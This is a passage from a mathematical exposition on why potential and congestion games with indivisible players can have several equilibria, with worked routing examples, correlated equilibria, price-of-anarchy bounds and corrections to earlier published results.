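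This function is convex but not strictly convex, so one might hope that strict convexity would remove the extra equilibria. It does not. Let both players instead have the cost

|x − y| + (x² + y²)/4,

again with x and y between 0 and 1. The first term is convex and the second strictly convex, so the sum is strictly convex, and its only minimum is at (0, 0). Suppose the players are at the same point. If one of them moves away by a small amount, the first term rises by that amount, while the second can fall by at most half of it, because the slope of x²/4 is x/2, which is never more than ½. So nobody gains by moving alone, and every point with x = y is an equilibrium.

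At x = y = ½, for example, the cost is 0.125. It rises to 0.2025 if one player moves to 0.4, but falls to 0.08 if both do. To first order, a small reduction ε by either player alone raises the cost by 0.75ε. The same reduction by both players lowers it by 0.5ε, rather than raising it by 1.5ε, the sum of the separate effects, because the first term stays at zero when the players move together.

In a routing game, the problem can arise only if a cost jumps, because continuous costs give a smooth potential. Suppose that in the three-node network, with a = 1 and b = 4, the cost of each direct link rises by 0.4 once its load exceeds 1, perhaps because a computing centre switches on a slower machine. Unless x = y, one of the direct links has a load of 1 + |x − y|. The potential becomes F + 0.4|x − y|, which is strictly convex with a kink along the line x = y.

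At x = y = 0.1, the detour costs 4.2 and the direct links, each with a load of exactly 1, cost 4. Traffic on the detour still does not gain by returning, because any amount, however small, would push the direct link over its limit and raise its cost above 4.4. The same is true at every point with x = y up to 0.2, where the detour costs 4.4. Whether x = y = 0.1 is an equilibrium depends on the definition. According to *Side-Constrained Dynamic Traffic Equilibria* (2022), Dafermos and Sparrow considered flows from which no small amount of traffic gains by moving, and proved in 1969 that these are the Wardrop equilibria if each link's cost is a continuous function of its own load. Here the costs jump, and x = y = 0.1 meets their condition but not Wardrop's, which compares costs at the present loads.

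### Randomised and coordinated play

The uniqueness results so far concern flows or choices without chance. In *Correlated equilibrium and potential games* (1997), Neyman proved a stronger result for games with finitely many players. It covers correlated equilibria, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. In these games, a mediator draws a combination of choices at random, from probabilities that everyone knows, and tells each player only their own choice. The probabilities form a correlated equilibrium if no player can lower their expected cost by departing from the advice while the others follow it.

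Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium, including those in which players randomise independently. Correlated equilibria also allow a mediator to coordinate the players. In the taxi game, the mediator could draw a time at random and tell both passengers, and neither would gain by ignoring it. A game with only one pure equilibrium can therefore still have several correlated ones.

Neyman's theorem, restated for costs, applies to games with a smooth, convex potential in which each player's set of choices is convex and costs are bounded. Every correlated equilibrium of such a game is a random mixture of minima of the potential. If the sets of choices are also closed and bounded and the potential is strictly convex, the game has exactly one correlated equilibrium, in which the mediator always recommends the minimum. For example, if one controller chooses x in the three-node network,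 another chooses y, and each has cost F(x, y), the only correlated equilibrium is x = y = 0.

*Correlated equilibrium and concave games* (Ui, 2008) extends the argument for the fluid. Suppose a mediator sometimes recommends a combination of choices other than the minimum. Each player considers moving a small fraction of the way from the recommended choice to their own part of the minimum. Because the potential is smooth, the first-order changes in the players' own costs add up to the change in the potential if they all moved together. Because the potential is convex, that joint move lowers it. Averaged over the mediator's recommendations, the sum of the players' changes in cost is therefore negative, so at least one player can expect to gain by departing from the advice. The argument does not apply to the kinked examples because their separate changes do not add up to the joint one.

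Ui's result also covers games without a potential. It assumes that the sets of choices are convex, closed and bounded, and it places a condition on the slope of each player's cost with respect to their own choice. Between any two different combinations of choices, the change in each player's slope times the change in that player's choice, summed over all players, must be positive. The game then has a single correlated equilibrium, which is also its single pure equilibrium. Rosen had shown in 1965 that the pure equilibrium is unique under the slope condition. In a game with a smooth potential, this condition holds exactly when the potential is strictly convex, so Neyman's uniqueness theorem is a special case. Ui also proves uniqueness under a weaker condition, in which each player's slope may first be multiplied by a positive factor that depends on that player's own choice.

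For example, let two players choose x and y between −1 and 1, with costs x² + xy for the first and y² − xy for the second. Raising y increases the slope of the first player's cost, but raising x lowers the slope of the second player's. With a potential, these two cross-effects would be equal, so the game has none. The slopes are 2x + y and 2y − x. If two combinations differ by u in x and by v in y, the total is

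(2u + v)u + (2v − u)v = 2u² + 2v²,

which is positive unless the combinations are the same. The first player's best choice is −y/2 and the second's is x/2, and both hold only at x = y = 0.

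## Where the proof fails when each player must take one route

The third step of the uniqueness proof adds up the effects of many tiny shifts of traffic. An indivisible player can only move a whole unit of traffic from one route to another, and the combined effect of several moves that large can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Two players' moves can each raise the potential when made alone but lower it when made together. An equilibrium only rules out improvements by one player at a time, so the potential may still be lower if several players move together.

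### Jumps that do not add up

Ui (2006), in *Discrete Concavity for Potential Games*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. Two players choose numbers x₁ and x₂, and both receive the payoff

−x₁² − x₂² + x₁x₂ + x₁/3 + x₂/2.

As in the taxi game, the shared payoff is itself a potential. With the signs reversed, so that the players minimise, both have the cost

C = x₁² + x₂² − x₁x₂ − x₁/3 − x₂/2.

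C is strictly convex because its matrix of second derivatives has eigenvalues 1 and 3. If each player can choose any number from 0 to 1, the proof applies and there is one equilibrium, where both partial derivatives of C are zero. This gives 2x₁ − x₂ = 1/3 and 2x₂ − x₁ = 1/2, so x₁ = 7/18 and x₂ = 4/9.

Now suppose that each player can choose only 0 or 1. The costs are:

| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
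| x₁ = 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| x₁ = 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

The point (0, 0) is an equilibrium because a player who switched alone would raise the cost from 0 to at least 1/2. But (1, 1) is also an equilibrium. Its cost is 1/6, which rises to 1/2 if only player 1 switches to 0 and to 2/3 if only player 2 does. If both switched, the cost would fall to 0.

We can see why the separate moves are misleading by splitting each change in C into a first-order part, which is the slope of C at (1, 1) times the distance moved, and a curvature part, which is the remainder.

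| Move from (1, 1) | First-order part | Curvature part | Change in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 switches to 0 | −2/3 | +1 | +1/3 |
| Player 2 switches to 0 | −1/2 | +1 | +1/2 |
| Both switch to 0 | −7/6 | +1 | −1/6 |

The first-order parts add up, as the proof requires, but the curvature parts do not. Each player's switch has a curvature part of 1, and so does the joint switch, because the term −x₁x₂ offsets half of the curvature when both players move in the same direction. If the players could move only a fraction t of the way, the first-order parts would shrink in proportion to t and the curvature parts in proportion to t², so for small enough t both players would want to leave (1, 1). Player 1 could lower the cost to 1/18 by moving to 2/3, but a player who has to go all the way to 0 overshoots that minimum and ends up with a cost of 1/2.

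When a player switches routes, strict convexity makes the curvature term in the change in potential positive. In the non-atomic game, strict convexity guarantees a single equilibrium, but here it also helps keep players on their current routes.

Ui points out that this game even satisfies a notion of concavity for functions on whole numbers, which Miller introduced in 1971. Such a function has an overall maximum at a point if changing any number of coordinates at once, each by at most one unit, never gives a higher value. At (1, 1), this test includes a comparison with (0, 0), but the equilibrium condition does not, because it considers only one player's change at a time. The difference is easy to overlook. According to Ui, Altman, Gaujal and Hordijk stated in 2000 that changing one coordinate at a time was enough for another class of discrete functions, and Murota later found a counterexample.

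Altman and Touati attribute the extra equilibria to gaps in the set of choices. But gaps do not always produce extra equilibria, and Ui gives a condition on the potential that prevents them. Gaps are also not the only cause, since the proof fails at the same step for the taxi game, where the set of choices is convex but the potentials are kinked.

In a routing game, we can trace the missing additivity to particular links. Take a link that costs k times its load, and let two players switch routes. Each switch changes the load on the link by +1, −1 or 0. From Rosenthal's sum, kn(n + 1)/2, the joint change in the link's term equals the two separate changes plus

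k × (load change from one player) × (load change from the other).

This extra amount is negative if one player joins the link while the other leaves it. Players who trade places on congested links can therefore gain together even if neither gains by moving alone. Rosenthal's two travellers are in this position at their worse equilibrium.

### The slack that holds players in place

We can rewrite the equilibrium condition for an indivisible player so that the costs of both routes are taken at the present loads. Let a player of size 1 use route r and consider route s. Links on both routes keep their loads, so they cancel. On a link e that belongs only to s, the load would rise from fₑ to fₑ + 1. The player stays on r if

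cost of r − cost of s, both at present loads ≤ the sum of cₑ(fₑ + 1) − cₑ(fₑ) over the links that belong only to s.

The left side is the saving a driver would expect from switching routes, judging by current journey times. The right side is the own-load effect on the new links. An indivisible player therefore keeps its route as long as the apparent saving is no larger than the own-load effect. For a non-atomic driver, the right side is zero and the inequality becomes Wardrop's condition. If journey times rise with load, the right side is positive for an indivisible player, who may then keep a route even when another looks faster, so extra equilibria can exist.

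In the earlier example of ten drivers and two roads, a lone driver on road 2 would appear to save one minute by switching, but the own-load effect of one minute cancels that saving. With two drivers on road 2, the apparent saving is two minutes, which is more than the own-load effect.

A network that Roughgarden calls the AAE example, after the initials of its discoverers, shows how much difference the slack can make. It has three nodes, u, v and w, with a link in each direction between every pair. The links into u have zero cost, and each of the other four has a cost equal to its load. There are four players, each with one unit of traffic. One travels from u to v, one from u to w, one from v to w and one from w to v. Each can go directly or through the third node.

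If everyone goes directly, each player has a cost of 1, and this is an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to go through the remaining node:

| Trip | Present cost | Direct link at present loads | Direct link after switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| u to v, through w | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| u to w, through v | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| v to w, through u | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| w to v, through u | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Each player would appear to save 1 by switching to the direct route, but their own load would add 1 to its cost. The players' costs total 10 and the potential is 8, whereas both would be 4 if everyone went directly. No single switch changes the potential, but it would fall by 2 if the two players from u switched together, because each would leave the link the other was joining.

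If a unit of fluid traffic made each trip instead, going directly would be the only equilibrium. The four costly links carry a total of 4 units when all traffic goes directly, and more if any traffic from u takes a detour. Each of these links has a cost equal to its load, so the potential is half the sum of the squared loads. It is lowest when each link carries exactly one unit, which happens only when all traffic goes directly.

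Roughgarden bounds the cost of such equilibria with a slightly looser version of the inequality, which adds the player's own load to every link of the new route, including links the player already uses. Summing over all players shows that if every player has the same size and every cost is affine with non-negative coefficients, no equilibrium costs more than 2.5 times the best possible flow. The AAE example reaches this bound. For fluid traffic with the same kind of costs, the bound is 4/3.

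The costly equilibrium in this example is fragile because any player can switch routes alone at no loss. If the player from u to v switches, the players from u to w and from w to v can then each save 2 by switching too. Piliouras, Gemp and colleagues (2026), in *Paradoxes of Game Theoretic Equilibria and Price of Anarchy*, prove that the equilibrium is unstable when players gradually adjust their choices in ways that lower the potential. They argue that judging networks by their worst case gives such equilibria too much weight.

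This objection does not apply to every extra equilibrium. In Ui's game, a player who switches away from (1, 1) while the other stays loses at least 1/3. Small changes in the costs would therefore not remove that equilibrium, and a small chance that one player will switch gives the other no reason to do the same.

### Why randomising does not restore uniqueness

Letting players randomise usually does not repair the proof. A driver can then take the north road with any probability from 0 to 1, so each player's set of choices has no gaps and is convex. Convex sets of choices and a smooth potential are two of the conditions of Neyman's theorem in *Correlated equilibrium and potential games*. But the theorem also requires the potential to be convex, and randomising replaces the potential with its expected value, which is usually not convex.

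In Ui's game, let player 1 choose 1 with probability p and player 2 choose 1 with probability q. The expected cost is

2p/3 + q/2 − pq.

The expected cost equals C when p and q are 0 or 1, but it has no squared terms. A player who chooses 1 with probability ½ has an expected cost equal to the average of the costs at 0 and 1, which is higher than the cost at ½. C is smallest at p = 7/18 and q = 4/9, where it is about −0.18 and the expected cost is about 0.31. Randomising therefore lets p and q take any value between 0 and 1, but it replaces the curved function C with one that is linear in each probability.

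In *Regular Potential Games*, Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017) write the expected potential of any finite potential game as a function that is linear in each player's own probabilities when the other players' probabilities are fixed. A function can be linear in each variable separately without being convex in all of them together. For example, pq is linear in p and in q, but it rises from the origin when both increase and falls when one increases and the other decreases.

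Two drivers and two identical roads make the shape of the expected potential easy to see. Each road costs as much as its load. If the drivers take different roads, Rosenthal's sum is 1 + 1 = 2, and if they share one it is 1 + 2 = 3. When they take the north road with probabilities p and q, the expected potential is

2 + pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 2.5 + 2(p − ½)(q − ½).

Suppose each driver chooses a road by tossing a fair coin. Each road has an expected cost of 1.5 for either driver, so neither can gain by changing their own probability, and this is an equilibrium. Its expected potential is 2.5. The table shows the results for nearby probabilities.

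| Change from p = q = ½ | p | q | Expected potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| One driver changes | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2.50 |
| Both favour the north road | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.52 |
| They favour different roads | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.48 |

The half-and-half point is a saddle of the potential, which rises in one direction and falls in another. The potential stays level in the two directions that a single driver controls, and the equilibrium condition involves only those two.

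Piliouras and colleagues prove that this is typical of mixed equilibria, those in which at least one player randomises. The expected potential is linear in each player's own probabilities, so every diagonal entry of its matrix of second derivatives is zero. The eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, which here is zero. Unless the whole matrix is zero, at least one eigenvalue is therefore negative, and the equilibrium is not a minimum. Their theorem applies only to comparisons between routes that players use with positive probability, and it excludes the special cases where the matrix is zero.

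Letting players randomise also keeps every pure equilibrium and can only add others, because the expected cost of a random choice is an average of the costs of single routes, and at a pure equilibrium none of those is lower than the player's present cost. Swenson and colleagues prove that, among potential games of a given size, all but a set of zero volume have a finite and odd number of equilibria, counting mixed ones. A typical potential game with two pure equilibria therefore has at least one mixed equilibrium. In the mixed equilibrium of Ui's game, player 1 chooses 1 with probability ½ and player 2 chooses it with probability ⅔. The expected cost is 1/3, which is higher than at either pure equilibrium.

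Swenson and colleagues also report that in almost all potential games, players who continuously adjust towards their best replies reach a pure equilibrium from almost every starting point. This is a reason to disregard the saddle points when predicting traffic. It does not settle whether players in Ui's game will reach (0, 0) or (1, 1), because that depends on where they start.

### Different loads and swapped names

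The two drivers on identical roads have two pure equilibria, which differ only in who takes which road. Ten drivers have 252 pure equilibria if we count by name, one for each way of choosing five drivers for the north road, but only one if we count by load. This multiplicity is trivial and occurs in any game where interchangeable players take different routes at equilibrium.

*Uniqueness of Equilibria in Atomic Splittable Polymatroid Congestion Games* (2015), which studies players who can split their demand, uses the phrase "uniqueness up to induced load on the resources" for games whose equilibria all have the same loads. The AAE example lacks even this weaker uniqueness, because the link from u to v carries one unit at one equilibrium and two at the other.

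Both kinds can occur in the same network. Cominetti and colleagues consider two drivers, each with half a unit of traffic, who travel from S to T. The upper route has a first link that costs as much as its load and a second link that always costs 1. The lower route has the same two kinds of link in the opposite order. A free link between the midpoints allows a zigzag route that uses both of the links that can become congested. Cominetti and colleagues point out that both drivers taking the zigzag is an equilibrium, where each pays 2, and that one driver on the upper route and one on the lower route is another, where each pays 1.5. Checking the remaining combinations gives two more sets of equilibrium loads:

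| Drivers' routes | Load on the upper route's first link | Load on the lower route's second link | Costs | Ways to assign the drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both zigzag | 1 | 1 | 2 and 2 | 1 |
| zigzag and upper | 1 | ½ | 1.5 and 2 | 2 |
| zigzag and lower | ½ | 1 | 1.5 and 2 | 2 |
| upper and lower | ½ | ½ | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2 |

There are seven equilibria if we distinguish between the drivers and four if we look only at the load on each link. The second and third rows are mirror images, but they count separately because a different link is busy in each. Swapping the drivers within either row changes which of them has the longer delay but not the loads.

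All four rows have a potential of 3, so minimizing it does not single out one of them. In Rosenthal's sum, a congested link contributes ½ with one driver and ½ + 1 = 1.5 with two, and each use of a constant link adds 1. If the traffic were a fluid, all of it would take the zigzag, which matches only the first row.

Even when all the pure equilibria have the same loads, a mixed equilibrium can also have different expected loads. Suppose four drivers choose between a north road and a south road, each with a cost equal to its load. Every pure equilibrium puts two drivers on each road. In one mixed equilibrium, one driver always goes north and each of the others goes north with probability ¼. A driver who randomises expects 1.5 other drivers on either road, so both roads have the same expected cost. The driver who always goes north expects 0.75 others there and would expect 2.25 on the south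 road. The expected loads are 1.75 in the north and 2.25 in the south.

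## Finding all the equilibria of a discrete game: a three-node example

We can find every pure equilibrium of the three-node network by hand. Altman and Touati proved that when the connections are indivisible, the equilibria are the states in which equally many connections from A and from B take the detour, as long as that number is at most b/(2a). The constants a and b set the costs of the crossing link and of the direct links. Their theorem is correct, but some of the conclusions they drew from it are not. The steps that lead to the theorem also work for other games whose players fall into a few interchangeable groups.

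### Describing the states by counts

With ten connections at each origin and two routes for each connection, there are 2²⁰ combinations of choices, just over a million. If we track only how many connections from A and from B take the detour, p and q, we have just the 121 points of the grid to check. In a game with more groups or routes, we would count how many members of each group take each route.

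A single-player move changes p or q by one. A connection from A or B can either leave the detour or join it, so there are four kinds of move. In general, a group with k routes has k(k − 1) kinds of move.

### One inequality for each move

For each move, we compare the player's present cost with the cost after the move, including the player's own load on the new links. Take a connection from A that is on the detour. It pays a(p + q)/N on the crossing link and b(N + p − q)/N on the link from B to C. If it returned to its direct link, the load there would rise from N − p + q to N − p + q + 1. It does not gain by returning if

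a(p + q) + b(N + p − q) ≤ b(N − p + q + 1),

which simplifies to a(p + q) + 2b(p − q) ≤ b. The other moves lead to similar inequalities:

| Move | Possible if | The player does not gain if |
|---|---|---|
| A connection from A leaves the detour | p ≥ 1 | a(p + q) + 2b(p − q) ≤ b |
| A connection from B leaves the detour | q ≥ 1 | a(p + q) − 2b(p − q) ≤ b |
| A connection from A joins the detour | p ≤ N − 1 | a(p + q + 1) + 2b(p − q) + b ≥ 0 |
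| A connection from B joins the detour | q ≤ N − 1 | a(p + q + 1) − 2b(p − q) + b ≥ 0 |

A state is a pure equilibrium exactly when it satisfies the inequality for every move possible in that state. The state from the earlier example, with N = 10, a = 1, b = 4, p = 3 and q = 1, violates the inequality for a connection from A that leaves the detour, because the left side is 20 and the right side is 4. Dividing the difference of 16 by N gives 1.6, the saving we found before.

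The potential offers a second way to derive the same inequalities, because no single-player move lowers it at a pure equilibrium. In the three-node network,

Φ(p − 1, q) − Φ(p, q) = [b − a(p + q) − 2b(p − q)]/N,

which is zero or positive exactly when a connection from A does not gain by leaving the detour. If the two derivations disagree, there is a slip in one of them, and a likely one is to forget the player's own load after the move.

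### Why the two numbers must be equal

If p is greater than q, at least one connection from A is on the detour, and in an equilibrium it must not gain by leaving. But p − q is at least 1, so 2b(p − q) is at least 2b and the left side of the inequality is greater than b, which means the state cannot be an equilibrium. By the same argument with the origins swapped, a state with q greater than p cannot be an equilibrium either.

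If more connections detour from A than from B, the link from B to C carries at least N + 1 connections and the link from A to C at most N − 1. A connection from A on the detour therefore crosses to the busier link. It would lower its cost by going back, because it would share its direct link with at most N − 1 others and avoid the cost of crossing.

When q = p, the terms in p − q disappear. The inequalities for joining the detour always hold because their left sides are positive, and the two inequalities for leaving it both reduce to 2ap ≤ b. The pure equilibria are therefore the states (p, p) for every whole number p from 0 up to the smaller of N and b/(2a).

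Altman and Touati derive p = q slightly differently. They combine the two inequalities for leaving the detour to show that the costs of the direct links differ by less than b/N. Since these costs can differ only by multiples of 2b/N, they must be equal. But if no connection from B uses the detour, the inequality for leaving it from B need not hold, so their argument does not cover states in which only one origin uses the detour. The argument above needs only one inequality at a time and covers these states too.

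The condition 2ap ≤ b comes from comparing a connection's apparent savings with its own-load effect. When p connections from each origin take the detour, both direct links carry N connections, so a detouring connection would appear to save the whole cost of the crossing link, 2ap/N, by switching to its direct link. But its own load would add b/N to the direct link's cost, so it stays on the detour as long as 2ap/N ≤ b/N.

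The derivation does not depend on costs that are proportional to load. Let g(n) be the cost of the crossing link with n connections on it and h(n) the cost of a direct link, with g positive for any load above zero and both rising with the load. The same argument shows that p and q must be equal, and the condition on p becomes

g(2p) ≤ h(N + 1) − h(N).

A fixed charge on the crossing link therefore reduces the number of equilibria, and a large enough charge leaves only p = 0.

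### Ten connections from each origin

Take a = 1, b = 7 and N = 10, so that b/(2a) = 3.5. There are four equilibria, with p = 0, 1, 2 and 3. At each state (p, p), both direct links cost 7, and the four possible moves reduce to two because the origins are in the same position. The costs are:

| p | On the detour now | After returning to the direct link | On the direct link now | After joining the detour |
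|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| 1 | 7.2 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 3 | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 7.0 | 8.6 |

At p = 3, a connection on the detour has a cost of 7.6, which would rise to 7.7 if it switched, so it stays. At p = 4, the detour costs 7.8 and a connection can reduce its cost to 7.7 by leaving, so p = 4 is not an equilibrium. A fixed charge of 0.6 on the crossing link would raise the cost of the detour at p = 1 to 7.8 and leave p = 0 as the only equilibrium, where no connection pays the charge.

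If we distinguish the players by name, there are 16,526 equilibria: one for p = 0, 100 for p = 1, 2,025 for p = 2 and 14,400 for p = 3.

The potential gives the same answer. The next table lists its value at each state (p, p), measured from its value at p = 0, and its values after the moves that are possible there:

| p | Potential at (p, p) | One connection leaves the detour | One connection joins it | One from each origin leaves together |
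|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0.8 | – |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 3.5 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 2.1 |

From p = 0 to p = 3, every move by a single connection raises the potential. At p = 4, a connection that leaves the detour lowers the potential by 0.1. But at every state above p = 0, the potential would fall if one connection from each origin left the detour together.

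### Why nobody leaves the detour

At p = 3, three connections from A reach C through B, and three from B reach C through A. This leaves the load on each direct link unchanged, but crossing between A and B adds 0.6 for each of the six. If one connection from A switched back alone, the link from A to C would still carry the three from B, so its load would rise to 11. The switch would save 0.6 on the crossing but add 0.7 on the direct link, so it would leave that connection worse off. The same is true for a connection from B.

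The connection from A could end up better off if a connection from B followed it. Once A's connection has returned to its direct link, a connection from B on the detour has a cost of 8.2, because it has to use the crowded link from A to C. It can reduce that by 1.2 by returning to its own direct link. Both connections then have a cost of 7.0, less than the 7.6 they started with. But this later gain is not part of the equilibrium condition. If connections could agree in pairs to switch together, only p = 0 would remain an equilibrium.

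The potential is shaped like a long valley along the diagonal of the grid, where p = q. A pair that switches together moves along the valley floor, while a connection that switches alone moves sideways up a wall. The fluid potential has curvature 2a = 2 along the diagonal and 4b = 28 across it. The steeper the walls are relative to the slope of the floor, the more states along the floor are equilibria.

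The smallest version of the game has one connection at each origin, and each connection can stay home or detour. If both detour, they trade places. With a = 1 and b = 7, each connection's cost is 7 if both stay home and 9 if they trade places. A connection that came home alone would have a cost of 14, so trading places is an equilibrium. The potential is 0 if both stay home, 8 if one detours and 3 if both do, so staying home is also an equilibrium. As in Ui's game with two choices for each player, the two equilibria are at opposite corners of a square.

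### What a search for the minimum misses

Any algorithm that minimises the potential would return p = 0 and miss the other three equilibria. *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games* (2024) notes that the equilibrium with the lowest potential is usually almost as efficient as the social optimum. Here it is the social optimum, so a planner who considered only this equilibrium would predict an empty crossing link and no loss of efficiency.

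Roughgarden describes the same limitation in proofs about efficiency. In a non-atomic game, all equilibria have the same cost, so a bound on the cost of the flow that minimizes the potential applies to every equilibrium. In an atomic game, the bound applies only to that equilibrium, and the others may have higher costs.

Letting players switch one at a time until nobody gains does not produce the full list either. If all twenty connections start on the detour, connections from the two origins take turns switching to their direct links until seven from each have switched, and the process stops at p = 3. If they all start on the direct links, nobody moves. Neither starting point leads to the equilibria at p = 1 and p = 2.

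The equilibrium that the players reach can depend on the order of their moves as much as on the starting point. Suppose three connections from B and none from A begin on the detour. The link from A to C then carries 13 connections and the link from B to C only 7, so a connection from B gains by returning to its direct link and one from A gains by joining the detour. Every switch that brings p and q closer together lowers the mover's cost, until they are equal. If all three connections from B return before anyone from A moves, the process ends at p = 0. If three connections from A join the detour first, it ends at p = 3. Mixed orders lead to p = 1 or p = 2. The players can therefore reach all four equilibria from the same starting point, even if they make only moves that lower their own cost.

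### How much the detours cost

The total cost to all the connections is the sum, over the links, of the load times the cost. In the three-node network this is

[a(p + q)² + 2b(p − q)² + 2bN²]/N,

which is smallest when p = q = 0. Everyone then uses a direct link, and the total is 2bN. At an equilibrium (p, p), the total is higher by 4ap²/N, so its ratio to the least possible cost is

1 + 2ap²/(bN²).

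With a = 1, b = 7 and N = 10, the least possible total is 140. At p = 3, six connections each incur an extra 0.6, which raises the total to 143.6 and the ratio to about 1.026. The ratios at p = 1 and p = 2 are about 1.003 and 1.011. Only the connections that detour are worse off, because a connection on a direct link incurs 7 at every equilibrium.

The price of anarchy is the ratio for the worst equilibrium, and the price of stability is the ratio for the best. The price of stability is 1 here because p = 0 is always an equilibrium. For the price of anarchy, Altman and Touati substitute p = b/(2a) into the ratio, which gives 1 + b/(2aN²). This formula is correct only if b/(2a) is a whole number no larger than N. In the example, b/(2a) is 3.5, so the formula's value of 1.035 would require three and a half connections from each origin to take the detour.

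Their count of the equilibria for large enough N, b/(2a) + 1, has the same problem, since it gives 4.5 in the example. The correct number is the whole part of b/(2a), plus one, as long as N is at least that whole part. With fewer connections, every p from 0 to N is an equilibrium, so there are N + 1.

The effect on the price of anarchy is largest when b is large. Altman and Touati conclude from their formula that the loss is unbounded, because for any number of players one can choose a and b to make the ratio as large as one likes. But no more than N connections from each origin can take the detour, and once all of them do, raising b further makes the direct links more expensive without adding any waste. The next table compares the two calculations for N = 10 and a = 1:

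| b | Largest equilibrium p | Number of equilibria | Price of anarchy | Altman and Touati's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.005 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 1.026 | 1.035 |
| 20 | 10 | 11 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 30 | 10 | 11 | 1.067 | 1.15 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 11 | 1.001 | 11 |

The top row also contradicts their remark that the price of anarchy exceeds 1 for any number of players. If b is less than 2a, even one connection from each origin would leave the detour, and the efficient state is the only equilibrium.

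The two limits on p give a general bound on the price of anarchy. Since 2ap is at most b, the extra term 2ap²/(bN²) is at most p/N². Since p is at most N, this is at most 1/N, so the price of anarchy is at most 1 + 1/N. It reaches that value when b = 2aN and every connection takes the detour. The largest ratio is 2, which occurs with a single connection at each origin and b = 2a. Each connection then has a delay of 4a if they all take the detour and 2a if none do.

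An unbounded loss would also contradict the bound of 2.5 mentioned earlier, which the discoverers of the AAE example, Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein, had proved in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow* (2005). Their proof begins with the fact that no player gains by switching to the route that he or she would take in the best flow. If each link's cost is k times its load, adding up these conditions for all players shows that the total cost at equilibrium is at most the sum over links of

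k × i × (j + 1),

where i is the link's load in the best flow and j its load at equilibrium. For whole numbers, i(j + 1) is never more than (5i² + j²)/3. The equilibrium cost is therefore at most five thirds of the best cost plus one third of itself, which means at most 2.5 times the best cost. The bound for the three-node network is tighter because its direct links carry the same loads at every equilibrium as in the best flow.

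### Checking the list

The most reliable check is to test every move by a single player. On the grid with N = 10, there are 220 pairs of neighbouring points. For each pair, we compare the potential at the two points and cross out the one with the higher value. The points that remain are the equilibria. With a = 1 and b = 7, they are (0, 0), (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). This check does not rely on p = q, so it would also reveal a mistake in that step. It also works if the two direct links have different costs, in which case the equilibria may not lie on the diagonal.

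If two neighbours have equal values, we cross out neither on the basis of that comparison. With b = 6 instead of 7, a connection on the detour at p = 3 has a cost of 6.6 and would have the same cost after returning. It does not gain by switching, so p = 3 is an equilibrium. In their example with one connection per origin, Altman and Touati derive the condition 3a ≤ a + b but then restate it as 2a < b, which omits the tie. When b = 2a, trading places is still an equilibrium, and it gives the ratio of 2.

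Points on the boundary of the grid need separate attention because some moves are impossible there. A condition for leaving a route applies only if somebody is using it. Suppose two parallel roads always take one minute and five minutes. The only equilibrium has everyone on the faster road. If we also required that a driver on the slower road not gain by switching, we would reject this equilibrium, even though there is no such driver. A formula may also allow more players on a route than there are. With a = 1, b = 30 and N = 10, the condition 2ap ≤ b allows p up to 15, but the list stops at p = 10. There the detour has a delay of 32, and a connection that returned alone would have a delay of 33.

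Larger games have too many states to check every one. *Integer Programming Games* (Carvalho, Dragotto and colleagues, 2023) reviews algorithms for games in which some or all of the players' choices are whole numbers. One of them, Sagratella's branching method, lists all the pure equilibria if each player's payoff is smooth and concave in that player's own choices, and the possible choices are defined by convex inequalities and whole-number requirements. Schwarze and Stein extended it to a wider range of payoffs. Carvalho and colleagues found no algorithm that was best for all such games.

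Special structure can make finding all the equilibria much easier, as in the three-node network. Khanchouche, Sbabou and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Equilibria in Two-Resource Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, give a short method for finding every pure equilibrium when players choose between two resources, such as two roads, even if they differ in how much they mind congestion. *Congestion load balancing game with losses* studies a symmetric load balancing game with indivisible players, in which links lose some of the traffic. The cost of a route is then not the sum of its link costs, but the game still has several symmetric equilibria, and their number depends on the parameters.

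A planner who only wants to know the highest total cost that an equilibrium can have does not need the full list. The Zero Regrets algorithm of Dragotto and Scatamacchia, which Carvalho and colleagues also review, optimises a chosen objective over the set of pure equilibria. Minimising total cost gives the best equilibrium and maximising it gives the worst, which are p = 0 and p = 3 in the example above.

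## Discrete games in which the equilibrium loads stay unique

The three-node network has several equilibria with different amounts of traffic on the crossing link, and they persist when the costs change slightly. In many other games with indivisible players, this does not happen. When all players choose among parallel links, the loads at any two equilibria differ by at most one player per link, and only if some costs are exactly equal. The same is true on a family of networks built from parallel links, as long as all players share one origin and one destination.

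### Parallel links

Suppose n players each choose one of several links between the same two points, and every link's cost strictly increases with its load. The loads always add up to n, so if two equilibria have different loads, some link e carries more players in the first than in the second, and some link f carries fewer.

Let link e have cost function c and carry i players in the first equilibrium and i′ in the second. Let link f have cost function d and carry j players in the first and j′ in the second. Loads are whole numbers, so i is at least i′ + 1 and j′ is at least j + 1. Then

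c(i) ≤ d(j + 1) ≤ d(j′) ≤ c(i′ + 1) ≤ c(i).

The first inequality holds because a player on e in the first equilibrium does not gain by moving to f. The third holds because a player on f in the second equilibrium does not gain by moving to e. The other two hold because costs rise with load. The chain starts and ends with the same number, so all its costs are equal. Since costs strictly rise, j′ must equal j + 1 and i must equal i′ + 1. Each link's load therefore differs by exactly one between the two equilibria, and the two links cost the same when each carries the higher of its two loads.

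For example, let three roads cost 2, 3 and 6 times their load:

| Drivers on the road | Road 1 | Road 2 | Road 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
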